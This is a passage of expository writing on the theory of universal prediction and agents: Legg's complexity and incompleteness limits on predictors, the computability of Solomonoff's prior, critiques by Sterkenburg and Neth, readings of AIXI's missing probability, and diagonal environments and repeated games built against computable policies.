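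Legg notes that a faster-growing computable limit, such as 2^(2^n), would also work, but the predictor then has to include a description of the limit. Every program for a sequence with a high prediction complexity therefore exceeds, infinitely often, any limit with a reasonably short description. Suppose a sequence has a prediction complexity of 1,000 bits, a limit takes 700 bits to describe, and the rest of the predictor takes 200 bits. If some program for the sequence eventually stayed within the limit, a 900-bit predictor would learn the sequence, which contradicts its prediction complexity of 1,000 bits. Seven hundred bits are enough to describe functions that grow faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height, and Legg calls sequences with high prediction complexity "practically impossible to compute".

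The delay arises in the construction in Theorem 6.1 because the program cannot write the next bit until every short predictor has output a prediction for every string up to the current length, and some predictors take extremely long to do so.

No single time limit covers all computable sequences. The bit-flipping construction also produces a sequence that the predictor in Lemma 6.2 always gets wrong. Computing the nth bit of that sequence takes on the order of 4^n steps, more than the predictor's limit of 2^n. A similar predictor with a limit of 2^(2^n) learns the sequence, but the construction then produces another that this predictor always gets wrong and that takes even longer to compute.

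### The limit on proofs

A formal system, such as Peano arithmetic for whole numbers, is a set of axioms and rules of inference for which a program can check every proof. Legg's Theorem 7.1 is about claims that a given predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n. For each formal system that can express such claims, there is a number m such that for any n above m, the system contains no proof of any true claim of this kind. There are infinitely many true ones, because Lemma 4.2 supplies a suitable predictor for every n and one can rewrite that predictor's program in endless ways.

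The argument uses a program that, for a chosen n, goes through all the proofs in the system one by one. If it finds a proof that some predictor p learns every sequence of complexity up to n, it prints p and stops. The program contains the axioms, the rules, the search code and the number n. Everything except n has a fixed length, and n takes little more than log₂ n bits. If the search succeeded, the program would be a short description of p. But Theorem 4.3 implies that p has no description much shorter than n bits, so for large n the search cannot succeed.

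Assume, for illustration, that the searcher is 500 bits long without n, and that the constant c in Theorem 4.3 is 100 bits.

- For n = 600, writing n takes 17 bits, so a successful search would describe p in 517 bits. Theorem 4.3 requires more than 500 bits, and there is no contradiction.
- For n = 617, the description is still 517 bits long, but p now needs more than 517. The contradiction sets in here.
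- For n = 1,000,000, the description is 530 bits long, and p needs more than 999,900.

Below 617, the argument doesn't rule out a proof, but it gives no reason to expect one. Legg estimates that m would be "in the order of 1000" for reasonable formal systems and reference machines. He doesn't derive the figure, and it depends on how briefly one can write the axioms and the proof search on the reference machine.

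Making the predictor longer doesn't help, because the theorem rules out a proof about any specific predictor, whatever its length. For n = 2,000, the predictor has 2^2001 versions, one for each possible value of h. A system that can prove Lemma 4.2 can also prove that at least one of these versions learns every sequence of complexity up to 2,000. But if m is about 1,000, the system cannot prove this of any particular version.

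One could add the correct statement about one version as a new axiom, and the enlarged system would then prove it. This does not contradict the theorem, because a searcher for the enlarged system has to contain the new axiom, and with it the roughly 2,000 bits of the predictor, which must come from outside the old system.

### The comparison with Chaitin's proof

Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Gregory Chaitin later proved a version about the complexity of a string, which is the length of the shortest program that prints it. For each suitable system, there is a number L such that the system cannot prove that any particular string has complexity above L, although all but finitely many strings do. In Chaitin's proof, a program searches for a proof in the system that some string has complexity above L, and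 prints the first such string it finds. If L is large enough, this program is shorter than L bits, so the string's complexity is below L, which contradicts what the system proved.

Legg notes that his proof has a similar structure to Chaitin's. Chaitin's statements are themselves about complexity, but Legg's are about what a predictor can learn, so he needs Theorem 4.3 to show that a predictor with this ability must be complex.

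He states the theorem for every consistent system that can express the claims, where consistent means that the system never proves both a statement and its negation. His proof also assumes that the predictor the search finds really does learn all the sequences in question, because it applies Theorem 4.3 to that predictor. Consistency doesn't guarantee this, since a consistent system can prove false statements. For example, if Peano arithmetic is consistent, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that it stays consistent when we add the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent.

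As stated, the theorem fails even for some consistent systems. One such system treats "p learns every sequence of complexity up to n" as an undefined relation between p and n, and has every statement of this form as an axiom. The system is consistent because nothing else in it restricts the relation, and it proves every statement of this form, true or false.

One way to repair the theorem is to assume that the system proves only true statements of this kind. The weaker assumption of consistency is enough if the system can also prove Theorem 4.3 and verify finite computations. The systems mathematicians usually work in, such as Peano arithmetic, can do both. Suppose such a system proves that p learns every sequence of complexity up to n. From Theorem 4.3, it can then prove that K(p) is above n − c. The searcher would find p after finitely many steps, which the system can verify, so the system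 can also prove that p has a description of a few hundred bits. For large n, these conclusions contradict each other, so the system is inconsistent. Consistency is also enough for Chaitin's theorem, because a system that can verify computations can refute any false claim that a string has no short program.

### Whether prediction must become an experimental science

Legg concludes from these results that developing very general predictors "must become mainly an experimental endeavour", because such predictors have to be very complex, complex predictors are hard to analyse, and beyond some point the proofs don't exist. He extends the conclusion to computable reinforcement learners, which have to predict rewards. Legg and colleagues repeated the argument in 2008.

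High Kolmogorov complexity is weaker evidence that a predictor is hard to analyse than it may seem, because it measures how much information a program contains, not how many working parts it has. With n = 1,000,000, the predictor in Lemma 4.2 is about a million bits long, but one paragraph can explain how it works, and nearly all of its complexity is in the number h. The obstacle to analysing it is that nobody can check whether h is right.

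Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Complexity and Intelligence* discusses a similar theorem, that a program that solves the halting problem for all machines up to a certain size must itself be at least about that large. He argues that the theorem limits what a solver of a given size can do, but does not imply that larger solvers can do more. Adding random bits to a program increases its complexity without making it better at mathematics. He would not expect a 500-state machine to come anywhere near solving the halting problem for all machines with up to 500 states, and would be astonished if one solved it for all machines with up to 50. He is replying to people who infer from the theorem that a closed system cannot make itself more intelligent, because its Kolmogorov complexity cannot grow.

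The same reasoning applies to Theorem 4.3. If c is 100 bits, a predictor of a million bits cannot learn every sequence of complexity up to two million, but it might not even learn all those of complexity up to 100. A short program, however, can be very capable. Yudkowsky imagines a 400-bit program that simulates a universe in which a civilisation develops mathematics over an immense period. The whole civilisation has a complexity of only 400 bits, but it still could not work out the behaviour of some programs of about that length. Likewise, a short predictor could do well on almost every sequence anyone is likely to meet and still fail on one only slightly more complex than itself.

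Theorem 7.1 rules out proving that a predictor is powerful, in the sense that it learns every sequence up to a high complexity, and experiments can't establish this either. A predictor can make any finite number of errors on a sequence and still learn it, so no finite test can show whether the errors have stopped for good. The hardest sequences also take too long to compute, so they can't be used in tests. If "powerful" instead means something that a test can measure, such as making few errors on the first million bits of certain sequences, Theorem 7.1 does not apply, and a proof may be possible.

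Mathematicians have proved many weaker guarantees. Lemma 6.2, for example, has a short proof and covers every sequence that a program can print within a given time limit. Legg and colleagues review guarantees for learners that start with a list of hypotheses, one of which is true, and give each a weight. They measure the error at each step by the squared Hellinger distance, which is 0 when the predicted probabilities are right and never exceeds 2. If the true hypothesis starts with weight w, a learner that averages the hypotheses by weight, as Solomonoff's predictor does, has a total expected error of at most ln(1/w), however long it runs. With 1,024 hypotheses of equal weight, that is less than 7. For a learner that follows only the hypothesis with the greatest current weight, the bound is 21/w, or about 21,500 in the same case, although the actual error is often much smaller.

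Prediction with expert advice doesn't require any of the hypotheses to be true. As Legg and colleagues explain, these methods choose at random among a set of predictors, or experts, based on their past performance. Their performance is guaranteed relative to the best expert in the set, whatever the source of the data. The random choice is important because a predictor that always copies the one with the best record, like the meta-predictor in Theorem 6.1, can do much worse than the best predictor. In the example, it was wrong eight times out of eight, while the best predictor made three errors.

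These guarantees are only as general as the set of hypotheses or experts. No program can list all the computable hypotheses and nothing else. Legg and colleagues consider a larger class, but the learner for that class is only limit-computable, like Solomonoff's predictor. They conclude that there is "no hope" for an implementable algorithm that can learn any computable data. This is correct if "any" means "all", but their report leaves out Lemma 6.2, which shows that for a predictor with unlimited time, the unavoidable failures involve only data that take an extraordinarily long time to generate.

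A more realistic theory has to limit the predictor's time as well. Legg first considers several other changes to the problem, but none helps. Giving the predictor an oracle, a device that answers questions no program can answer, makes the theory less realistic. Limiting only the time the sequence's program can use makes the problem trivial, because the predictor in Lemma 6.2 then learns every sequence. Limiting the program's memory also makes it trivial, because a machine with a fixed amount of memory has finitely many states and must eventually repeat itself.

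The remaining option is to limit both the predictor and the program that generates the sequence, and to ask how fast the predictor learns as well as whether it does. Flipping a bit takes almost no time, so a fast predictor still fails on some sequence that is also fast to generate. The failures are therefore no longer confined to extremely slow programs. Legg expects this version to be much harder to analyse. His case for experiment is strongest here, but it rests on the difficulty of the mathematics, not on his incompleteness theorem.

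## Whether Solomonoff's predictor escapes the construction

Solomonoff's predictor learns every computable sequence, which no computable predictor can do. It is universal if that is all universality requires. But if a universal predictor must also be a possible method itself and predict about as well as any other possible method, the diagonal argument is a problem again.

### A mixture of all computable measures

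A simpler predictor than Solomonoff's already learns every computable sequence. A measure assigns a probability to every finite string, so that the probabilities of x0 and x1 add up to the probability of x. It is computable if a program can calculate these probabilities to any accuracy. One computable measure treats the bits as fair coin tosses, and another is certain that the sequence will be 101010…. There are only countably many computable measures, so we can give each measure μᵢ a positive weight wᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1, and define the mixture

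ξ(x) = Σ wᵢ μᵢ(x).

The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities given to its successive bits, so the total log loss of a measure μ on x is −log₂ μ(x). The mixture is a sum that includes the term wᵢμᵢ(x). Hence

ξ(x) ≥ wᵢ μᵢ(x), and so −log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ μᵢ(x) − log₂ wᵢ.

The mixture's regret relative to μᵢ is its total loss minus that of μᵢ, and it is never more than −log₂ wᵢ. If wᵢ is 1/1,024, this bound is 10 bits, however long the sequence. So if μᵢ loses 300 bits on the first 1,000 bits of a sequence, the mixture loses at most 310, and if μᵢ loses 200,000 bits on the first million, the mixture loses at most 200,010.

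The mixture therefore learns every computable sequence. One component assigns probability 1 to every bit of the sequence and has zero loss, so the mixture's total loss never exceeds a fixed number of bits. The loss can stay bounded only if the probability the mixture assigns to the correct next bit tends to 1.

The regret bound holds on every sequence, including incomputable ones. Sterkenburg connects it with Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction, which tries to show only that induction will succeed if any method does. If every possible prediction method is computable, then each one corresponds to a component of the mixture, and the mixture never loses much more than any of them. This guarantee is weaker than learning every sequence that some component learns, which Sterkenburg notes we cannot expect of the mixture. A component whose probabilities approach 1 slowly can have an unlimited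 total loss, and the bound allows the mixture to lose as much in occasional large errors.

The mixture predicts about as well as any computable measure, but the diagonal argument shows that it is not computable itself. If it were, the bit-flipping construction would produce a computable sequence on which the mixture loses about one bit at every step. But one of the mixture's components assigns that sequence probability 1, so the mixture's total loss on it is bounded. If that component has a weight of 1/1,024, the bound is 10 bits, and the contradiction appears within a dozen steps. Each component is computable, but no program can list all the computable measures and nothing else, so no program can add them up.

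### Admitting programs that stop printing

The same difficulty arises with functions on the whole numbers, and it has a well-known workaround there. A total computable function has a program that returns an answer for every input. No program can list all such functions, just as none can list all computable sequences. If a program could list them as f₁, f₂, f₃, …, then g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1 would be total and computable but missing from the list.

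If we also allow partial functions, whose programs may run forever on some inputs, we can list every function in the class by listing all programs. The function g is then on the list, say in place k. If g had a value at k, that value would have to be one more than itself, so the program for g runs forever on input k and there is no contradiction. A universal machine computes a partial function that reproduces all the others and belongs to the same class.

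Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov's, made Solomonoff's theory rigorous around 1970 by taking the corresponding step for probabilities. A machine that reads random bits and prints output it cannot erase may stop printing, so the probabilities that its output begins with each possible string form a semimeasure.

Suppose, for example, that a machine reads two random bits. On 00 it prints 000…, on 01 it prints 0111…, on 11 it prints 111…, and on 10 it prints a single 0 and then nothing. The probability that its output begins with 0 is 3/4, but it is only 1/4 for 00 and 1/4 for 01. The missing 1/4 is the probability that the machine prints nothing after the first 0.

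These semimeasures are approximable from below. To approximate the probability of x, a program runs the machine on more and more inputs for longer and longer, and adds an input's weight once the machine's output on it begins with x. The total rises towards the true probability and never exceeds it, but one cannot tell how far below it the total still is.

A program can list all these machines, and one of them is universal. Feeding random bits to the universal machine gives Solomonoff's prior M. This prior is approximable from below, so it belongs to the class, and it is also a mixture of all the semimeasures in the class. For every semimeasure ν in the class, there is therefore a positive constant c such that M(x) ≥ c·ν(x) for every x. *On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors* calls an element with this property universal. The regret bound uses only this inequality, so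 the bound holds for M too.

We could not get the same result by leaving out the machines that stop printing, because no algorithm can determine which programs compute proper measures, as Wyeth and Hutter (2025) explain in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*.

The bit-flipping construction does not produce a computable sequence when we apply it to M. It has to compare M(x0) with M(x1), but we can compute only lower bounds on these values. Because the bounds may still rise, they do not always show which value is greater.

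### How the argument returns for predictions

Prediction requires the conditional probability M(x1)/M(x), not just M(x). Suppose the current lower bounds are 0.2 for M(x1) and 0.4 for M(x), which gives a ratio of 0.5. If the bound for M(x) later rises to 0.5 while the other stays the same, the ratio falls to 0.4. The estimate of the ratio can therefore fall as well as rise.

This only shows that the obvious method does not approximate the ratio from below. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gave the first proof that no method can. The proof uses an earlier theorem that there is an incomputable sequence in which every second bit copies the one before it, but on which M never becomes permanently confident of the copies. If the conditional probabilities could be approximated from below, one could define a semimeasure that uses M's predictions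 for the odd-numbered bits and is certain that each even-numbered bit is a copy. This semimeasure would belong to the class, so M could be smaller than it by at most a constant factor. But on this sequence M keeps losing probability on the copies, so the ratio of M to the semimeasure falls to zero.

Sterkenburg has a shorter proof. Suppose the conditional probabilities were approximable from below. Then whenever the predictor gave a 1 a probability above one half, a program would eventually detect this. The program could then build a sequence as follows.

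1. For every number t, approximate the probability of another 1 after t ones, running all these calculations in parallel. Stop when one of them exceeds one half. This must happen, because 111… is a computable sequence and the predictor learns it.
2. Write that many ones, followed by a 0.
3. Look in the same way for a number of further ones after which the predictor again gives a 1 a probability above one half. This must happen too, because the bits written so far followed by endless ones are also a computable sequence.
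4. Write those ones and another 0, and repeat forever.

If the first search stops at five ones and the second at eight, the sequence begins 111110111111110. The sequence is computable because the program generates it, so the predictor should learn it. But the predictor gives every zero a probability below one half, so it does not learn the sequence. The assumption must therefore be false.

The bit-flipping construction has to determine at every step which bit has a probability of at most one half. Here the program only has to detect when a probability has risen above one half, which it can do with lower bounds alone. Sterkenburg points out that this is essentially Putnam's original construction against Carnap. The same proof shows that there is no universal predictor among those whose predictions can be approximated from below.

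### Halting oracles and higher levels

Solomonoff's predictor is limit-computable, but no limit-computable predictor is universal when all such predictors count as possible methods. The first construction shows this if it can use a halting oracle, which answers whether any given program ever stops.

A lemma in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* shows that with such an oracle, one can compute any limit-computable quantity to any desired accuracy. Given a program whose estimates converge to the quantity, one writes a second program that searches for a later estimate that differs from the hundredth by more than 0.001, and asks the oracle whether this search ever stops. If it does, one asks the same about the hundred-and-first estimate, and so on. Because the estimates converge, the oracle eventually answers no, and the estimate being tested is then within 0.001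 of the true value.

We can therefore use the oracle to compute any limit-computable predictor's predictions and write the bit to which it gives lower probability, with the same small tolerance for near-ties as before. The resulting sequence is limit-computable, and another limit-computable predictor gives probability 1 to every bit of it. For Solomonoff's predictor, this construction produces a sequence on which the probability it gives to the correct next bit does not tend to 1. The sequence is not computable, so this is consistent with the predictor learning every computable sequence, but it shows that Solomonoff's predictor is not the best limit-computable predictor.

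Stronger oracles do not help. Programs that use a halting oracle have their own halting problem, which only a stronger oracle can solve. Repeating this step gives an endless series of levels called the arithmetical hierarchy. Sterkenburg shows that at every level, the first construction defeats the predictors computable with that level's oracle, and the second defeats those approximable from below with it.

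### The best compromise, or no universal method

One response is that Solomonoff's predictor is as close to universal as a method can be. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* supports this view by comparing seven classes of measures and semimeasures. The largest of these that a limit-computable universal semimeasure can cover is the class of semimeasures approximable from below. Leike and Hutter also treat limit-computability as the minimum for an ideal model, because it allows an anytime algorithm, which one can stop at any moment for a provisional answer. A related defence is that incomputability cannot count against the proposal, since Putnam's proof shows that every optimal method must be incomputable. Sterkenburg finds this defence in Jaakko Hintikka and in Solomonoff's later work.

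Sterkenburg objects that nobody can predict with provisional answers and keep the guarantee. A forecaster who has to announce a probability today must stop the approximation at some point. If a computable rule decides when to stop, even one that allows more time at every step, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, and the bit-flipping construction defeats it. If no computable rule decides, no program can do what the forecaster does, so the predictor is still unattainable.

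Sterkenburg argues that even if we drop the requirement that the predictor be a possible method, its ability to learn every computable sequence is no reason to prefer it. The mixture of computable measures can do this too, and its probabilities add up properly. He also rejects the view that Solomonoff's predictor is a compromise between computability and universality. If both are required, a predictor that narrowly misses each meets neither requirement, and we should conclude that there is no universal prediction method.

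The two sides accept the same theorems but disagree about what a method is. If a method is something that a person or a machine could follow, Sterkenburg's objection seems decisive. The objection does not affect the error and regret bounds, which hold for Solomonoff's predictor whether or not anyone can compute it, so the predictor can still serve as a standard of comparison. Solomonoff called it a "gold standard" for systems that learn from data. Sterkenburg doubts that this standard gives much guidance, because every computable predictor counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's for some choice of reference machine and time limit. The advice to approximate the standard then rules out no computable predictor, unless there is a reason to prefer one reference machine over another.

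### Neth's dilemma

Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that two common defences of Solomonoff's predictor do not work together. The first is that the dependence of its predictions on the reference machine disappears in the long run, because any two Solomonoff priors agree on which events have probability zero, and so, by a theorem of Blackwell and Dubins, their predictions almost surely merge as the data accumulate. The second is that, although the predictor is incomputable, it has computable approximations, which limit how long each program may run.

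Neth argues that the approximations need not merge. A computable prior gives probability zero to the computable sequence that the diagonal construction builds against it, but another computable prior may give that sequence positive probability.

For example, let prior A treat the bits as fair coin tosses, and let prior B give half its weight to A and half to the sequence 000…. If only zeros appear, A always gives the next zero a probability of one half, while B gives it a probability above 0.999999 after 20 zeros. B's probability that the zeros will go on forever tends to 1, while A's remains 0, so their disagreement about this grows with the evidence. Before seeing any data, B gives a probability of one half to endless zeros, and therefore to this growing disagreement. Neth cites a general theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that if one prior gives positive probability to an event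 that another gives probability zero, the first also gives positive probability to the two moving towards maximal disagreement.

A defense based on merging therefore requires priors that nobody can compute. Approximating the priors removes the guarantee that the reference machine's influence will disappear, and the choice of approximation adds another source of disagreement.

One response would be to accept only approximations that give probability zero to the same events. Neth answers that these approximations would then all exclude some of the same computable sequences from the start, although Solomonoff's prior was meant to exclude none. Excluding them might be acceptable if they all took extraordinarily long to compute, like the sequences that the predictor in Legg's Lemma 6.2 fails to learn. But this defence would assume more about the world than that it is computable, and the extra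 assumption would need its own justification.

A referee suggested to Neth that someone's real prior might be Solomonoff's, and that they might use the approximations only to calculate and report its probabilities. Neth accepts that this would avoid the dilemma if anyone could have such a prior, but thinks it plausible that a physical agent can only represent and act on a computable one. Whether an agent could have Solomonoff's prior depends on what it takes to have a prior, which Neth leaves open. The dilemma doesn't arise for subjective Bayesians, who regard every prior as an expression of personal assumptions.

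The argument shows only that merging is not guaranteed. Neth deliberately leaves the method of approximation unspecified, so the approximations people would actually choose could still agree on most of the data they are given.

### What the missing probability means

The missing probability does not affect a predictor that only has to guess the more likely bit, because the guess depends only on whether M(x0) or M(x1) is greater. It matters when the predictor has to give probabilities, and more so when an agent has to decide how good or bad the missing cases are.

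After printing a 0, the machine in the earlier example gives probability 1/3 to another 0 and 1/3 to a 1, so the probabilities add up to only 2/3. Solomonoff's remedy was to normalise, which here means scaling both probabilities up to 1/2. Neth notes that Bayesians have a reason to want this, because someone whose probabilities do not add up to 1 can be led to accept bets that are certain to lose money overall. But Leike and Hutter show that the normalised prior is only limit-computable, and Sterkenburg asks why one should not then mix all limit-computable measures instead. Leike and Hutter also prove that if one removes the contribution of every program that stops printing, the result on some universal machines is not even limit-computable.

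We can also read the missing probability literally, as the probability that the sequence ends. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret it as AIXI's estimate of the probability of its own death. They prove that, for an agent that maximises value, dying is equivalent to entering a state where every reward is 0. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, death is therefore the worst outcome, but if we shift them to lie between −1 and 0, death is the best, and an agent that knows its environment will seek it.

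Sterkenburg sees a tension in such readings. The theory is supposed to be general because a sequence of bits can encode anything, so it is unclear why the end of the universe should have to be represented outside the sequence. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match an actual chance of death.

They propose treating the missing probability as ignorance instead. In the example, the probability of another 0 could then be anything from 1/3 to 2/3, depending on how the missing third is divided. To choose an action, their agent considers every way of dividing the missing probability and values each policy by its worst case. When rewards are never negative and can be 0, the worst case is a reward of 0 forever, so this value equals the one under the death reading.

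The two readings can disagree when 0 is not a possible reward. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, a safe action always gives a reward of 1. A risky action gives a reward of 2, but each time there is a probability of one half that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. With weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on for successive steps, always taking the safe action has a value of 1. Always taking the risky action has a value of 2/3 if an ending means no further rewards. If the missing probability represents ignorance and the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, the worst case after an ending is a reward of 1 at every step. Always taking the risky action then has a value of 4/3, which is better than always taking the safe one. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst, and suggest looking for a philosophically justified way to normalise instead.

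## Environments built against a given agent

The bit-flipping construction carries over from predictors to agents with little change. Let P be a computable policy that chooses between two actions, 0 and 1. At every step, the environment runs P on the history so far and gives a reward of 1 if the agent's action differs from P's choice and 0 if it is the same.

An agent that follows P gets a reward of 0 at every step. The opposite policy, which takes the action that P would not take after the same history, gets a reward of 1 at every step. P therefore has value 0 and the opposite policy has value 1, which is the largest possible gap on this scale.

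As in the construction against predictors, the environment ν is at most slightly more complex than the policy it is built against:

K(ν) ≤ K(P) + c,

where c is the length of the code that runs P and compares the actions.

For example, let P start with action 0, repeat its action after a reward of 1, and switch actions after a reward of 0.

| Step | P's action | Reward | Opposite policy's action | Reward |
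|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This environment rewards action 1 on odd steps and action 0 on even steps, whatever the agent does. P would repeat the agent's last action if it was the rewarded one and switch if it was not. In both cases P would choose the action that was rewarded on the last step, so the other action earns the next reward.

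### Whether Legg's limits apply to agents

Legg remarks that his results extend to computable reinforcement learners because they have to predict rewards. He gives no separate proof, and reinforcement learners do not always have to predict rewards. Suppose action 0 earns a reward that follows an extremely complex sequence, while action 1 never earns anything. Always taking action 0 is the best policy, and it requires no prediction.

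The conclusion still follows, because prediction tasks are themselves environments. Any policy that eventually guesses correctly in every such task up to some complexity can be turned into a predictor. The predictor runs the policy, supplies it with the bits and rewards that its guesses would have produced, and uses its next action as the prediction. By Theorem 4.3, a predictor for every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of about n. Turning the policy into a predictor takes only a fixed amount of extra code, so the theorem applies to the policy too.

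The environment that rewards deviating from P gives a stronger result, which is that even a very low standard of performance requires a complex policy. Suppose a deterministic policy P achieves at least one per cent of the best possible value in every environment of complexity up to n. The environment built against P must then have complexity above n. Its complexity is at most K(P) + c for some constant c, so K(P) > n − c.

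### An irreversible first action

Leike and Hutter use an environment that depends only on the policy's first action. If the agent takes that action, it goes to "hell", where every reward is 0, and otherwise it goes to "heaven", where every reward is 1.

An environment that punishes a policy's first action is computable even if the policy is not. With two possible actions, there are only two environments of this kind, and each has a short program. One of them punishes the policy's first action, even if we can't tell which. AIXI has a definite first action once we fix the universal prior and a rule for breaking ties, so it has such an environment too. The environment that rewards deviating from the policy at every step depends on the policy's choices after infinitely many histories, so the construction provides a program for it only if the policy is computable.

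The agent cannot correct its mistake, as with the trap in the earlier two-action example. A predictor, by contrast, can guess the first bit wrong and still get every later bit right. With a discount factor of 0.9, it loses only a tenth of the total value.

Agents can do much worse than predictors even when they are able to recover from mistakes. Fortnow and Whang, in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, give an example from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. A player earns 3 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, 4 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for cooperating with a defector. The opponent defects until the player makes a particular sequence of moves, and then cooperates for as long as the player defects. A player who knows the sequence can soon earn 4 per round, but one who has not found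 it earns at most 1.

For any deterministic player, there is a sequence of 20 binary moves that it does not make in the first 2^20 (about a million) rounds, because there are 2^20 such sequences and each round completes at most one. An opponent with only 21 internal states can therefore keep the player's earnings low for a million rounds by withholding high payoffs until the player makes that sequence. Each failed attempt rules out only one of about a million possible sequences, whereas an error in bit prediction reveals the correct bit.

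Fortnow and Whang call a strategy "vengeful" if it punishes a player forever for an early action. Gilboa and Samet had excluded such opponents by considering only those that can always get back to any of their states. Fortnow and Whang include them but allow a grace period, comparing a strategy only with others that make the same moves in some initial stretch of the game. By this standard, every policy is optimal in the heaven-or-hell environment once it has taken its first action, even if that action sent it to hell permanently, because it is compared only with policies that took the same action.

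Traps also limit how far Legg's remark applies to agents. A policy's values in the two heaven-or-hell environments, one for each first action, add up to 1, so no policy gets more than half of the best value in both. Both environments have short programs, so unless n is very small, no policy gets more than half of the best value in every environment of complexity up to n. A longer predictor can learn more sequences (Lemma 4.2), but a more complex agent still cannot meet this standard. The lower bound on the complexity of agents that meet it is therefore true only because there are none. Legg's results remain informative for narrower classes, such as prediction tasks.

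### Whether these environments are unfair

In Leike and Hutter's definition, an environment takes only the agent's actions as input, even if its program contains a copy of the agent's policy. Two agents with completely different programs therefore get the same rewards if they take the same actions. This answers the objection that such a copy rigs the environment. The environment also need not contain anything that resembles the policy, as with the one in the table, which alternates the rewarded action.

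Hostile environments can also arise unintentionally. Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, considers two players who try to learn each other's behaviour. In Matching Pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and the first wins if the coins match while the second wins if they differ. If the first player uses a deterministic strategy, an opponent who plays the best reply to it wins every round. The opponent is only trying to win, but has the same effect as the environment that rewards deviating.

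In another of Nachbar's games, a version of Chicken, each player earns 0 or 1 if both choose the same action and 9 or 10 if they choose different ones. A deterministic strategy is wrong in every round when its environment is another player using the same strategy, because both players choose the same action and each would have earned more by choosing the other one.

We do choose the environment after the policy, so the objection is correct on that point. Choosing it this way shows that every policy fails in some environment, but not that an agent is likely to encounter that environment.

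### Policies that toss coins

The construction against coin-tossing predictors also works against coin-tossing policies. The environment can compute the probability of each action, though not the results of the tosses, and reward only the less likely of two actions. The policy then earns at most about one half per step on average, while a policy that always takes the rewarded action earns 1. If there are ten actions and the environment rewards only the least likely one, the policy earns at most a tenth.

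An environment receives the action before it gives the reward, but it must give the same reward to any agent that takes that action after the same history. It therefore cannot wait for the agent's coin toss and punish the resulting action for that agent alone. If it punished every action, no policy could do better, and we would learn nothing about this one.

In both heaven-or-hell environments, an agent that tosses a fair coin for its first action has a value of one half, because every reward is 1 half of the time and 0 the other half. Randomising also does little against the opponent that waits for a secret sequence of 20 moves, because for any coin-tossing player there is a sequence that it has less than an even chance of making in the first 500,000 rounds.

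Nachbar points out that a strategy can avoid bad results without being optimal. A player who tosses a fair coin in Matching Pennies breaks even on average against every opponent, including one who always shows heads and could be beaten every round. Nachbar also proves that if a randomised strategy is a best reply to a player's beliefs in a discounted game, so is any deterministic strategy that uses only actions the randomised one might have taken. An agent that maximises expected value therefore never needs to randomise.

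### The weight of hostile environments

Under the usual universal prior, an environment ν has weight 2^(−K(ν)). Suppose a policy has a complexity of 100 bits and the code that turns it into a hostile environment takes 20 bits. If the environment has no description shorter than the combined 120 bits, its weight is 2^(−120), about 7.5 × 10^(−37). Failing completely in this environment reduces the policy's value in the universal mixture by at most that amount.

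A shorter policy can lose more, because the hostile environment built against it is also shorter and so has more weight. For a policy of 10 bits, the hostile environment takes 30 bits and has a weight of about one in a billion, which is 2^90 times the weight of a 120-bit environment.

A hostile environment may also have a much shorter program than one that contains the policy. The length of a heaven-or-hell environment, for example, does not depend on the policy. If its program takes 25 bits, every policy, including AIXI and policies with a complexity of a million bits, has a hostile environment with a weight of about 3 × 10^(−8). On a reference machine that treats the two actions alike, the environment that rewards the first action punished by the hostile one has about the same weight, so the gain from one offsets the loss from the other. But a reference machine can be chosen to give one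 of them nearly all the weight.

The weights limit only how much an environment built against an agent affects that agent's average performance across environments. The agent still gets no reward in that environment, however small the environment's weight is.

### Opponents with no computable best reply

Each hostile environment described so far is built against a particular policy. Although no computable sequence defeats every computable predictor, a single computable environment can prevent every computable policy from being optimal.

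Nachbar and Zame (1996), in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, prove that in a large class of games, including the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, some computable strategies have no computable best response. A best response always exists in discounted games, but for these strategies no program can play one. Earlier work had mostly restricted players to finite automata, machines with a fixed amount of memory. Every strategy an automaton can play has a best response that an automaton can play, although finding it may require a Turing machine. Nachbar and Zame asked whether allowing Turing machines as players would remove this gap between playing a best response and finding one, and found that it does not.

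*A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies* (Dargaj and Simonsen, 2020) explains that the proof uses two sets that no program can separate. One contains the numbers of programs that output 0 when given their own number as input, and the other contains the numbers of programs that output something else.

At step n, the agent must guess whether program n, given the number n, outputs 0 or something else. The environment keeps running every program the agent has guessed about. Every reward is 1 until one of these programs finishes with an output that contradicts the agent's guess, and every reward after that is 0. If a program never finishes, neither guess about it affects the rewards.

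A policy that guesses correctly about every program that finishes gets a reward of 1 forever, but no computable policy P can do this. We can write a program that takes a number n, works out what P would guess at step n if all its rewards had been 1, and outputs the opposite. This program has its own number, and P's guess about it is wrong. Every computable policy therefore eventually gets a reward of 0 forever in this environment.

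A computable policy can still be nearly optimal here. With a discount fraction of 0.9, the next 44 steps account for more than 99 per cent of the remaining value. If a policy runs each program for 44 steps before guessing about it, and guesses 0 if the program hasn't finished, its value after every history is within one percentage point of the best still achievable. Nachbar notes that nearly optimal computable policies exist whenever a player's beliefs about the opponent are computable, since a program can then work out the best plan for a long enough stretch of the game. But this policy also ends up with a reward of 0 forever, because it will guess wrong about some slower program. It is still nearly optimal because, when it makes that guess, discounting gives the distant consequences almost no weight.

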